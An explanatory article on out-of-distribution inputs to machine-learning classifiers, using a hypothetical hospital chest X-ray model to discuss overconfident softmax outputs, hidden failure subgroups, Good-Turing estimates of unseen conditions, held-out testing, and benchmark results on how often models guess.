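# Out-of-distribution cases: when a model may decide without human review

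## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and returns one answer from a list its designers fixed in advance. Hospitals use classifiers to read scans, and carmakers use them to recognise road signs. Each model learns from a collection of examples, called its training data. Engineers call an input unlike any of those examples an out-of-distribution (OOD) case. The model will usually still return an answer, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether that answer may take effect before a person reviews the case.

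A hypothetical hospital group trains a model on 20,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal, and then sends it 100,000 new X-rays a year, 10% of them abnormal. One of the new X-rays shows a disease that was absent from the training set. The model labels it "normal" with 98% confidence. Nothing in the output distinguishes this error from the thousands of correct "normal" answers, and if no radiologist looks at the X-ray, the patient goes home untreated.

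The error is realistic. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained chest X-ray models on three common diseases and a "no disease" label, leaving six other findings, including fractures and collapsed lungs, out of the training films. The models tended to label the omitted findings "no disease". The loss of accuracy was small when averaged over the whole test set, and the models still flagged films as abnormal when an omitted disease appeared alongside a familiar one. The problem arose in films where the omitted disease appeared alone.

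### How a classifier arrives at an answer

The last layer of a typical neural network produces one raw score for each answer on the list. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores z into probabilities:

p(answer k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The model returns the answer with the largest probability. Suppose the film with the unknown disease gets a raw score of 3.1 for "normal" and −0.9 for "abnormal". Softmax gives "normal" a probability of 98.2% and "abnormal" 1.8%. The probabilities must add up to 1, so none is left over for "neither" or "unlike anything in the training data". They depend only on the gap between the raw scores, so scores of −6 and −10 would give the same 98.2%. The figure means only that "normal" fits much better than "abnormal", and the film may fit neither well.

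The hospital group's training set is a balanced dataset, meaning that its designers deliberately included equal numbers of examples for each label. Half the training films are abnormal, compared with a tenth of the films in daily use. If the model's probabilities were accurate on the training films, the odds of "abnormal" must be divided by nine in daily use, so a film scored at 50% has only a 10% chance of being abnormal. For the film with the unknown disease, this correction makes the error worse by raising the confidence in "normal" from 98.2% to 99.8%. Balancing the labels also does not ensure that the abnormal half includes every disease.

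*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model for handwritten digits that receives a picture of a cactus. The model has no "cactus" label, so the best it can do is show very high uncertainty or abstain, but it may do neither. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. Training rewards the model for finding those features, but not for learning what distinguishes animals from aircraft.

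Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common family of networks, confidence need not fall as inputs get stranger. These networks divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and compute a linear function within each. If you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays inside one region. There the raw scores grow in proportion to the multiplier, at different rates for different answers, so the gap between the top score and the others widens without limit and softmax pushes the top probability towards 100%.

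It is less clear how much this matters for X-rays. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale an image up forever, and Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem does not directly apply to images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that intuitions drawn from such simple settings are misleading. It says that a deep network's confidence depends on how strongly an input shows the features learnt in training and on how familiar their combination is, so a strange image may well produce a lower score. The two positions are compatible, because low confidence may be a useful warning even though high confidence does not prove that an X-ray resembles the training data.

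A model that writes free text can also misread an unfamiliar input, even though it doesn't have to choose from a short list of answers. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the radiology company Harrison.ai, describes a test with a computer-generated X-ray of an apple inside a human chest. The company's model reported a breast prosthesis and maintained this with high confidence when challenged. The same model answered correctly when given Röntgen's 1890s X-ray of a hand and a deliberately off-topic question, and its confidence fell to 0.76, compared with about 0.80 on ordinary films. Each test used a single image, and the company has not yet calibrated the confidence signal, so the results show only that the failure can happen in a current system. Harrison.ai adds a separate check that rejects inputs it identifies as OOD.

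A classifier has no such check by default. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways of adding one, which researchers have studied since 1970. In the simplest form, described in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the designers add a "reject" label to the possible answers, and the model returns it whenever its top probability falls below a threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. It may be ambiguous, because similar films are sometimes normal and sometimes abnormal, or it may be novel, because the training data contain little or nothing like it. A threshold on the top probability suits ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones. With the threshold at 90%, the film with the unknown disease still passes, because the model's top probability is 98%.

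### Outliers, OOD cases and unseen cases

An in-distribution case is the same kind of case as those in the training data. For the hospital group, that means an adult's film from one of its own scanners, showing healthy lungs or a disease that appears in the 20,000 films. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that every later case will be of this kind. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption.

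An outlier is a case far from most others, but it may still be in-distribution. If heart width among the group's patients follows a bell curve, about one patient in 370 will be more than three standard deviations from the average. About 270 of the year's 100,000 films will therefore be outliers on that measurement, even if the patients and machines are no different from before.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) case comes from a different source than the training data or is of a different kind. A chest X-ray from another hospital's portable scanner is OOD, even if it shows ordinary pneumonia and a radiologist would find nothing odd about it.

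An unseen case belongs to a kind with no example in the training data, whether or not it looks unusual. The *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for chest X-ray models in which the organisers withheld six findings from training: enlarged lymph nodes, air-filled spaces in the lung called bullae, goitre, infarction, low bone density and scoliosis. Scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, is not unusual, but it counts as unseen because the training data contain no examples of it. The missing mass is the probability that the next case is unseen. At a missing mass of 0.1%, the hospital group would receive about 100 unseen films a year.

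The kind of change also matters. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates changes in the categories from changes in everything else about the image. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. For example, if the group buys a scanner that produces brighter images, a film showing pneumonia should still be labeled "abnormal". With a new class, the right answer is not among those the model can give. If somebody sends the chest model a film of a hand, neither "normal" nor "abnormal" is correct. A single film can combine both changes.

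An unseen disease is also a new class if the model's list of possible answers doesn't include the right one. This is the case for a model that names diseases, but not for the hospital group's model, which may correctly answer "abnormal". *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with the same two answers, trained without any known tuberculosis cases. The model still separated films with tuberculosis from films without it well, but it did much worse on COVID-19, which was also absent from training. This is probably partly because many films from patients without COVID-19 showed other abnormalities, and many COVID-19 patients have normal-looking films.

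Designers generally want a model to handle a covariate shift and to refuse an input only when it belongs to a new class. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model may have to refuse any input that differs from its training data, including images from a new scanner.

### Three gaps in a traffic-sign detector

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its makers have shown that it works and in which it is allowed to run. A case can fall within this domain and still be one the model does not handle well. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that must recognise traffic signs.

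A car developed for Europe might meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating domain and which no claim about the car's safety covered. It might also meet a European sign so rare that it appears in only a few training images. That sign is inside the operating domain, so the car should handle it, but the model had too little data to learn it. In a third case, the data cover the sign adequately, but the model still fails to learn it because the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings made the model worse at recognising this sign.

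The hospital group can run into all three. A child's film may reach a model approved for adults. A disease may have only three examples among the 20,000 films, or none, like the one in the opening example. Or several hundred films may show broken collarbones, all correctly labelled, and the model still misses them because these errors barely lower its average accuracy. The group can keep children's films away from the model and collect more films of the rare disease. To fix the collarbone errors, it has to change how it trains the model, and a search for films unlike the training data may never find those films.

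It is more useful to count the rare disease as OOD, because the patient's risk depends on what the model learnt. A statistician might object that the disease is in-distribution, since it was present among the group's patients all along. Hodge and colleagues treat the corresponding traffic sign as OOD with respect to the model, though inside the operating domain. They also note that for a car meant to drive itself anywhere, the operating domain is the whole world. The Chinese sign is then inside the domain too, and the car should be able to recognise it.

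### Who makes the final decision

The terms below describe what can happen to a case on its way through the hospital.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | A number that indicates how unlike the training data a case is | A film from an unfamiliar scanner might score high |
| Defer | To pass a case to a person instead of deciding it | The system sends a high-scoring film to a radiologist |
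| Automated share | The fraction of cases the model decides alone, called coverage in the technical literature | 80% if the model decides 80,000 of the 100,000 films |
| Final decision | An output that takes effect without a person examining the case first | A "normal" report goes out and no radiologist opens the film |
| Automation bias | People's tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny | A tired radiologist signs off "normal" after a glance |
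| Fallback | The action a system takes when it should not decide and no person has answered | The film stays marked "unread" and the ward gets an alert |

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about final decisions. Some hold that a person must always decide, however good the model's record. Others would let the model decide whenever that would cause less expected harm than having a person decide, where expected harm is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the damage it does. A third group would base the model's authority on the kind of decision, so that it might clear a routine X-ray alone but never be allowed to refuse a patient treatment.

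## Estimating how many cases a balanced dataset leaves out

Ordinary training gives rare cases little weight because it adjusts a model to reduce its average error. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), by MGH CLAI, a clinical AI group at Massachusetts General Hospital, recommends that developers report the gap between a model's accuracy on common presentations and its accuracy on rare ones. A model that gets 95% of typical cases right and 60% of rare ones has a gap of 35 points, which its overall accuracy would hardly reveal. Balancing a dataset, the usual remedy for neglected labels, evens out only the labels that were recorded and adds no examples of kinds that nobody collected.

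### What balancing changes

Suppose the hospital group starts with all its films from one earlier year, 90,000 normal and 10,000 abnormal. A model could reach 90% accuracy by always answering "normal". *Deep Learning Meets Oversampling* (2025) divides the remedies for this imbalance into those that change the data and those that change how the model learns. The group can duplicate abnormal films (oversampling), discard normal ones (undersampling), or keep every film and count each error on an abnormal film nine times (reweighting). It can also collect more abnormal films, which is slower and costs more.

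The group undersamples, keeping all 10,000 abnormal films and a random 10,000 of the 90,000 normal ones, for a balanced set of 20,000. The 80,000 discarded films may include every example of some kinds of healthy chest. If five of the normal films show a particular harmless variation in the ribs, the probability that all five are discarded is (8/9)^5, or about 55%. The model may then call the next patient with that variation abnormal. Undersampling a diseased group would be more dangerous, because it could remove rare forms of disease in the same way. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026), which is about finding defects in drainage pipes, also warns that undersampling can remove valuable information, and it cites evidence that random oversampling generally works better.

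Oversampling keeps every film, but the copies it adds contain no new information, and the model may memorise them. Some methods generate synthetic examples instead, which can add variety within the kinds of case already in the data. These examples can also miss part of that variety or be misleading, according to *Rebalancing with Calibrated Sub-classes (RCS)* (2025). A generator trained only on pneumonia and fractures has no information about a third disease.

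Reweighting has the same limit. The total error that training tries to reduce is a sum over kinds of case:

total error = Σ (weight of kind k) × (number of films of kind k) × (average error on kind k)

If the number of films is zero, the term is zero whatever the weight. Only collecting more films can change that number, and people usually collect more of what they already know is rare.

A dataset can have many examples of a label but few of a particular kind within it. In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) studied a standard set of handwritten digits in which only 377 of the 5,842 fours (about 6%) have a closed, triangular shape. They scored each test digit by how closely the network's internal activity matched its usual activity for that answer. The network misread 11% of the 356 digits with unusually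 low scores, against 0.9% of all test digits. When small teams of volunteers compared the lowest-scoring fours with the highest-scoring ones, eight of the nine teams noticed the triangular shape. People can collect more examples of such a group once they recognise it, but no one had labelled the triangular fours beforehand.

### Failures hidden inside a label

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term hidden stratification for unrecognised groups of this sort, on which a model may do badly while its average looks good. They looked for such groups by relabelling test films in more detail, reviewing a model's mistakes for patterns, and clustering films with a program. Performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

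The model studied in the relabelling detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. A radiologist's labels also helped to split up the "abnormal" category in a set of bone and joint X-rays, where the model had the same two possible answers as the hospital group's model. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random abnormal film above a random normal one, was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for films showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the lower score for degenerative disease was unlikely to harm patients, since the disease is rarely an urgent finding.

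The review of mistakes found a more serious problem in a chest X-ray model. The model detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87, in line with published results, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, who were in most danger. Automatic clustering partly recovered this split, with drains on 17% of the films in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error one. Clustering did not separate the groups usefully in the bone and joint films.

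A model trained on balanced labels can still be less reliable on some images than on others. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, trained models for three chest findings on about 39,000 films each, half positive and half negative, and balanced the test sets too. They grouped the test films by their mixture of coarse and fine image detail. AUROC varied up to nearly twice as much between these groups as between random groups with the same sizes and label proportions. Three of the four test collections came from outside the training source, so a change of hospital may account for some of the variation.

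Clustering should find at least some hidden groups, because a model's answer depends only on the features it extracts from an image. If two groups had identical features, the model would perform equally well on both, so a large gap in accuracy implies a difference that a program could detect. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *No Subclass Left Behind*, but they also found that standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. They had to divide the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and then filter out the spurious ones.

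In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on chest X-rays and skin lesions. They sorted the images into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and image features from a separate general-purpose model, without diagnoses or patient records. Accuracy was around 90% for most groups of chest X-rays but below 60% for some. For one group of 738 skin lesions, it was 5%.

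*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis by the same team, used 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and camera position, and from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model caught only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Some gaps remained unexplained. The detection rate for enlarged hearts differed by 24 percentage points between two groups with similar recorded characteristics.

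Part of this contrast comes from the method. The program used the model's predictions to form the groups, so it could gather films that the model tended to call positive. Such a group will have few missed cases and many false alarms. Only one group differed significantly from the rest on AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off. The groups are still useful for deciding where to look for errors, and the researchers suggest sending films from high-error groups to specialists even if nobody can explain the errors.

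Very small groups are still hard to find. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, added radiology reports and image records to the clustering. Their method usually found the weaknesses they had planted, but it favoured large clusters and became unstable when some training labels were wrong. Results improved when they raised the weak group's share of the test set from 20% to 30%, but a condition on one film in 10,000 is far rarer than that. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, inferred missing attributes, such as age group and camera position, from the image itself. When they added these attributes to five existing training methods for chest X-rays, accuracy on the worst group rose for four and fell for the fifth, which had been the strongest.

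All these searches need at least a few films from the group they are looking for. The hospital group can't measure an error rate or form a cluster for a condition with no films, but it can estimate how often such conditions will appear.

### Counting the conditions seen once

Medical data are usually long-tailed, meaning a few conditions account for most films and many others appear only occasionally. If 300 rare conditions each appeared on one abnormal film in 50,000, the hospital group, with 10,000 abnormal films a year, would see each condition about once in five years. Together the 300 conditions would make up 0.6% of abnormal films, and a random training sample of 10,000 would miss about 246 of them. About 49 of the next year's abnormal films would show a condition absent from that sample. Doubling the sample to 20,000 would reduce that number only to about 40.

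In practice nobody knows how many rare conditions exist or how common each one is. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require this information. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, by McAllester and Schapire, reports that Alan Turing developed the estimate during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, and that his colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

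The method treats each training film in turn as if it were the next new film, removing it and checking whether its condition appears among the remaining 9,999. The condition will be missing only if it appears exactly once in the whole set. If 60 conditions appear once, this happens for 60 of the 10,000 films, so about 0.6% of new abnormal films should show a condition that the training films lack.

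The algebra gives the same result. Let n be the number of abnormal training films, and let p be the probability that a random abnormal film shows a particular condition. All n films miss that condition with probability (1 − p)^n. The missing mass is the total probability of the missed conditions, so its expected value is:

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n

A condition appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all conditions gives the expected number seen once, written f₁, and dividing by n gives:

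expected f₁ / n = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − p) in each term. That factor is almost 1 for a rare condition, while a common condition adds almost nothing to either sum because it is nearly certain to appear more than once. Hence:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n = 60 / 10,000 = 0.6%

McAllester and Schapire prove that, on average, this estimate is too high by at most 1/n, or one film in 10,000. With 10,000 abnormal films a year, the hospital group should expect about 60 of kinds missing from the dataset, or 0.06% of all 100,000 films. This excludes unusual kinds of normal chest, which would need a separate count.

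Some of the 60 films may show the same condition, so statisticians estimate the number of new conditions with a related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) distinguishes from the missing mass. For a second sample as large as the first, the estimate is the number of conditions seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. If 30 conditions appear twice and the counts keep falling from there, the estimate is between 30 and 60 new conditions.

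The group can also estimate how many films will show a condition that has just one training example. The Good-Turing formula for this is 2f₂ / (n − 1), where f₂ is the number of conditions seen twice. With f₂ at 30, that adds another 0.6%, or about 60 films a year. One example may have taught the model very little about these conditions, even though they don't count as unseen.

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) gives a new proof that the missing mass can be estimated with an average squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many films roughly halve the typical error. It also extends the result to missing items with a property chosen in advance, which is useful because some unseen conditions matter much more than others. The hospital group could list beforehand the conditions that need same-day treatment. If 15 of the 60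 conditions seen once are on that list, it should expect about 15 films a year to show an unseen urgent condition.

The figure of 60 describes only how often unseen conditions arrive. Measuring how often the model gets them wrong takes a separate test, because a model can sometimes recognise a film as abnormal without having seen the disease, as the earlier tuberculosis example showed. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues show that error on unseen cases may differ greatly from the ordinary measured error, even with a large sample. Such a difference would barely change the overall average. If the model detected 95% of familiar abnormal films and none of the unseen ones, it would still detect 94.4% of abnormal films overall.

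### How far off the estimate could be

A hospital planning its staffing needs a range as well as a single number. McAllester and Schapire provide an upper limit that holds for any mix of conditions, however common or rare each one is. With probability at least 1 − δ:

missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With n = 10,000, the second term is 9.2 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 9.8%. That would allow as many as 980 unseen films a year, 16 times the estimate. Their two-sided bound is too loose to be useful at this sample size, since it allows an error of 79 percentage points in either direction. To reduce the second term to 0.6 points, the group would need about 2.4 million abnormal training films.

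The limit is this loose because it must cover every possible mix, including ones very unlike the group's. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) derives an approximate formula for the average squared error, which can be filled in from the observed counts:

average squared error ≈ (1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

With 60 conditions seen once and 30 seen twice, the square root of this is about 0.11 percentage points, or 11 films a year. The number of unseen films that arrive in any one year also varies by chance, which brings the typical error to about 13 films, so between 35 and 85 unseen films in a year would be unsurprising. For the least favourable mix of conditions, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* puts the typical error in the estimate at about 0.8 percentage points, or 79 films.

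Simulations support the more optimistic range when the assumptions hold. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) compared the estimate with the true missing mass for two artificial populations of 100 kinds, one with all kinds equally common and one with each kind rarer than the last. The estimate was close to the true value in both. The group can reasonably plan around 60 films if it treats the range of 35 to 85 as an approximation and 980 as the guaranteed limit. Neither range allows for mistakes in the counts or a change in the patients.

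### What can distort the count

The calculation assumes that the training films and the new films are independent draws from the same mix of conditions. The hospital group's 10,000 abnormal films fit this assumption reasonably well, because the group kept every abnormal film from an ordinary year. If it had also balanced the diseases against each other, or added films from a teaching collection, the number of conditions seen once would depend on the designers' choices rather than on the patients. The group should therefore count these conditions before it balances anything. If it duplicated every abnormal film first, all 60 conditions seen once would appear twice, and the estimate would fall to zero even though the duplicates add no information.

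Duplicates can also be present from the start. A patient with a rare disease may have three films taken in a week, so the disease is counted three times though only one patient had it. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* explains that software that removes identical files can't detect neighbouring scan slices, recompressed copies or different images of the same patient. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) found many near-duplicates in drone footage after a random split put similar video frames on both sides of the split. They also warn that rare scenarios may be entirely absent from training data.

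Counting patients instead of films avoids this problem. If the 10,000 abnormal films came from 8,000 patients, and 100 conditions occurred in only one patient each, the estimate would be 100/8,000, or 1.25% of new patients. That is about twice the figure from counting films.

People also have to decide what counts as a kind. If radiologists record "pneumonia" as one condition, it appears thousands of times. If they divide it by cause, location and severity, some combinations will appear only once, and the estimate will rise even though the films haven't changed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect with data from motion sensors. Describing each recording by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. Each time, a larger share of recordings fell into kinds with few examples. In a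 sample of 275 hospital admissions, about 95% had a main diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times. Most detailed codes would have few examples in a sample that small from any hospital, so the 95% can't be assumed to hold for larger datasets.

No definition is correct for every purpose. A sensible one separates conditions that look different on a film or need different treatment, and the group should settle on it before counting. Errors in the records also affect the estimate, because a misspelt diagnosis can look like a new condition seen once. If ten of the 60 were such errors, the estimate would drop to 0.5%.

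Many films show several findings at once, which the simple version does not allow for. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) adapts the method to such data and gives a confidence interval that needs only the total number of findings, the number seen once and the number seen twice. The missing mass here is the expected number of new findings on the next film, so a film with two new findings counts twice.

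### Why the estimate fails when the world changes

The Good-Turing method was designed to predict the next item from a fixed distribution, as McAllester and Ortiz put it. The conditions seen once in last year's films carry information about other conditions that were circulating last year, but not about a disease that did not yet exist. Even with a perfect count and a very large archive, a hospital that made this calculation in 2018 would have left COVID-19 out of its estimate.

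If a new disease accounted for 2% of the hospital group's abnormal films, it would add 200 unseen films a year to the expected 60. The estimate would stay at 0.6% until someone added new films to the count. Adding more old films would not correct it, and might make the group more confident in the wrong figure.

A new device can have the same effect. Surgeons may start using an implant that appears in none of the training images, or a hospital may buy a scanner that produces a different kind of image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that new treatments and previously unseen diseases can make a list of labels obsolete at any time. Conditions already known to medicine can also become more common in a group's caseload. If the group opens a clinic for people with a rare lung disease, it may see conditions every week that it used to see once in several years.

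The group can check whether the mix of cases has changed by having radiologists label 1,000 recent abnormal films and count those with a condition absent from the training set. At a missing mass of 0.6%, they should find about six. Finding 25 would be strong evidence that the mix had changed and that the group needed a new estimate. The check works only after the new cases start to arrive, so it can't protect the first patients who have them.

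## Testing the model on cases kept out of its training

The hospital group expects about 60 films a year to show a condition missing from the training data. To find out how many of these the model would wrongly label "normal", the group has to test it on films that differ from the training data in a similar way, and the standard test contains very few of those.

Engineers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and use it only for testing. If the group sets aside a fifth of its 20,000 films, the test set has 4,000, half of them abnormal, from the same hospitals, scanners and months as the other 16,000. Testing on these gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on films of the same kind. The random split makes the closed-world assumption true of the test data, but not necessarily of films that arrive later.

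A random test set does include some unseen cases. It will contain about 12 of the 60 conditions that appear once in the data, and both films for one or two of the 30 conditions that appear twice. That makes about 14 test films with a condition absent from the training part. If the model missed all 14, its detection rate over the 2,000 abnormal test films would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. If it detected seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on such films would run from 23% to 77%.

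### Withholding a hospital, a period or a disease

The group can learn more by withholding a whole hospital. Suppose it has films from five hospitals. It trains the model on films from four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested the model on each hospital once. A random split might give 94% accuracy, while the five withheld hospitals give 93%, 92%, 91%, 90% and 79%. The average is 89%, but the group should investigate the hospital with 79%, which may have a scanner or a group of patients that the other four lack.

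Results from five hospitals are weak evidence about a sixth, however many films each hospital supplied. If each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, the sixth has a one-in-six chance of scoring below 79%, the lowest of the five scores. With n tested hospitals the chance is 1/(n + 1), so the group would need to test 19 hospitals to bring it down to 5%.

To test for gradual change, the group trains the model on films from January to September and tests it on films from October to December. A random split would let the model learn from December's films before it is tested on November's, an advantage it will never have in use. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of change that build up or appear over time, such as cameras that start to produce blurred images, worn mountings that vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. The test can reveal only changes that had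 begun by the end of December.

The closest test for unseen diseases is to withhold a disease from training. The group removes every film that shows a disease such as tuberculosis, retrains the model, and tests it on the removed films, then repeats the process with other diseases. The test films should show only the withheld disease, because Shi and colleagues found that films that also show a familiar disease are easier to flag.

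The choice of disease also affects the result. The test will be too easy if the group withholds pneumonia in the left lung but keeps pneumonia in the right, so the group should withhold whole families of related diseases. It also needs enough films of each withheld disease. With 200 films, a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. A disease with 200 films is not rare, however, and truly rare diseases may be harder or easier for the model to detect.

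### Measuring accuracy and confidence separately

Two models can have the same accuracy on a disease kept out of their training and carry very different risks. Suppose each gets 60 of 100 films of that disease right, and the group lets a model decide without human review when its confidence is above 90%.

| | Right, above 90% | Right, below 90% | Wrong, above 90% | Wrong, below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
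| Model A | 55 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |

Model A would decide 90 films alone and get 35 wrong. Model B would decide 45 alone, get 5 wrong and send the other 55 to a radiologist. A novelty score, computed separately from the answer, might catch some of Model A's confident errors, but the group would first have to know about them.

Whether accuracy or confidence is the more useful measurement depends on what has changed. Hodge and colleagues describe a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a covariate shift like this one, the model can still be right, so its accuracy at night is worth measuring and improving. The same is true of the X-ray model's accuracy on films from a new scanner.

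A model that must pick an answer from a fixed list gets every case of a new class wrong, so measuring its accuracy on those cases is pointless. If it must choose among 14 named diseases and 0.5% of films show only a fifteenth, it will get at least 0.5% of films wrong, however well it has learnt the 14. Engineers should measure how often it declines to answer or shows low confidence. They could test the hospital group's two-answer model this way on films of hands and on blank exposures. Adding a third answer, "other", would help mainly with inputs that resemble the engineers' examples of "other".

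### Common objects in unusual settings

All these tests require control over the training data, which a hospital that buys a large commercial model doesn't have. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *OODBench*, which tests vision-language models. These models take an image and a question and reply in text, and most of their makers do not disclose the training data. The researchers therefore looked for common objects that a model has probably learnt poorly because they are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form.

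Lin and colleagues took labelled photographs from four public collections, two of which contain street scenes for research on self-driving cars. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each label matched its image. An object counted as out-of-distribution if its score fell below a threshold or if a wrong label scored higher. The researchers classed an object as hard if both models flagged it and as simple if only one did, and people checked a sample. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 22,000 of them simple and 18,000 hard. Each object has two questions with opposite answers, one on whether it is in the image and one on whether it is absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

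All ten models did much worse on the hard items than on familiar ones, with scores on the hard items ranging from 58.5% to 68.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92.0% on familiar items, 73.4% on simple OOD items and 65.1% on hard ones. Google's Gemini fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. Many of the errors were missed objects. One open model, LLaVA-NeXT, recognised 84% of the familiar objects and 41% of the hard ones. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on hard items by about ten points, but it lowered GPT-4o's score on familiar items from 92.0% to 78.1%.

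The method of selection explains part of the drop. If two models fail to match an object with its image, the object may be small or half hidden, and a third model or a person may struggle with it for the same reason. Lin and colleagues repeated the selection with other scoring models, and accuracy changed by about two points at most, so the result does not depend on one particular pair of models. But changing the scoring models still doesn't separate unfamiliar objects from objects that are hard to see.

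The models are also old. One of the GPT-4o versions dates from August 2024, and the open models are mostly small, so their scores are poor estimates of how the leading models of late 2026 would score. But the scores do show that a model can get above 90% on ordinary pictures and below 70% on awkward pictures of the same kinds of object. There is less evidence on newer medical systems. Harrison.ai's apple test, for instance, used a single image.

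### Changing familiar clinical questions

Testers can also alter a question that may have been in a language model's training data. In 2025, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 medical examination questions with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should choose the new option because the diagnosis is no longer listed, but one that links the question's wording to a remembered answer may pick a wrong option. Accuracy fell for all six models, by about nine percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and by about 38 points for Llama 3.3.

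The new option serves the same purpose as the "neither" label that the X-ray model lacks, so the test measures whether a model can reject every familiar answer. Ruling out every listed diagnosis can be harder than recognising the right one, and physicians might also lose some accuracy on the altered questions, so the drop does not prove that the models were only matching patterns. DeepSeek-R1's smaller loss suggests that newer reasoning models may do better, but these results do not measure that.

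Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, includes a broader test of this kind, AA-Symmetry, in its 2026 Decision Index v2.1. The test checks whether a model's decision holds when testers move or reword the options or negate the question. Another part of the index consists of multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. A hospital could build a similar test from 200 of its past cases by writing two variants of each, one that keeps the right answer and one that changes it. The hospital would then count how often the model wrongly changes its answer and how often it wrongly keeps it.

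### How often language models guess

A model that does not know an answer can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions that call for a written answer, and the models have no tools for looking anything up. The firm reports accuracy separately from what it calls the hallucination rate:

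hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

For every 100 questions they failed to answer correctly, the leading models below gave between four and 59 wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

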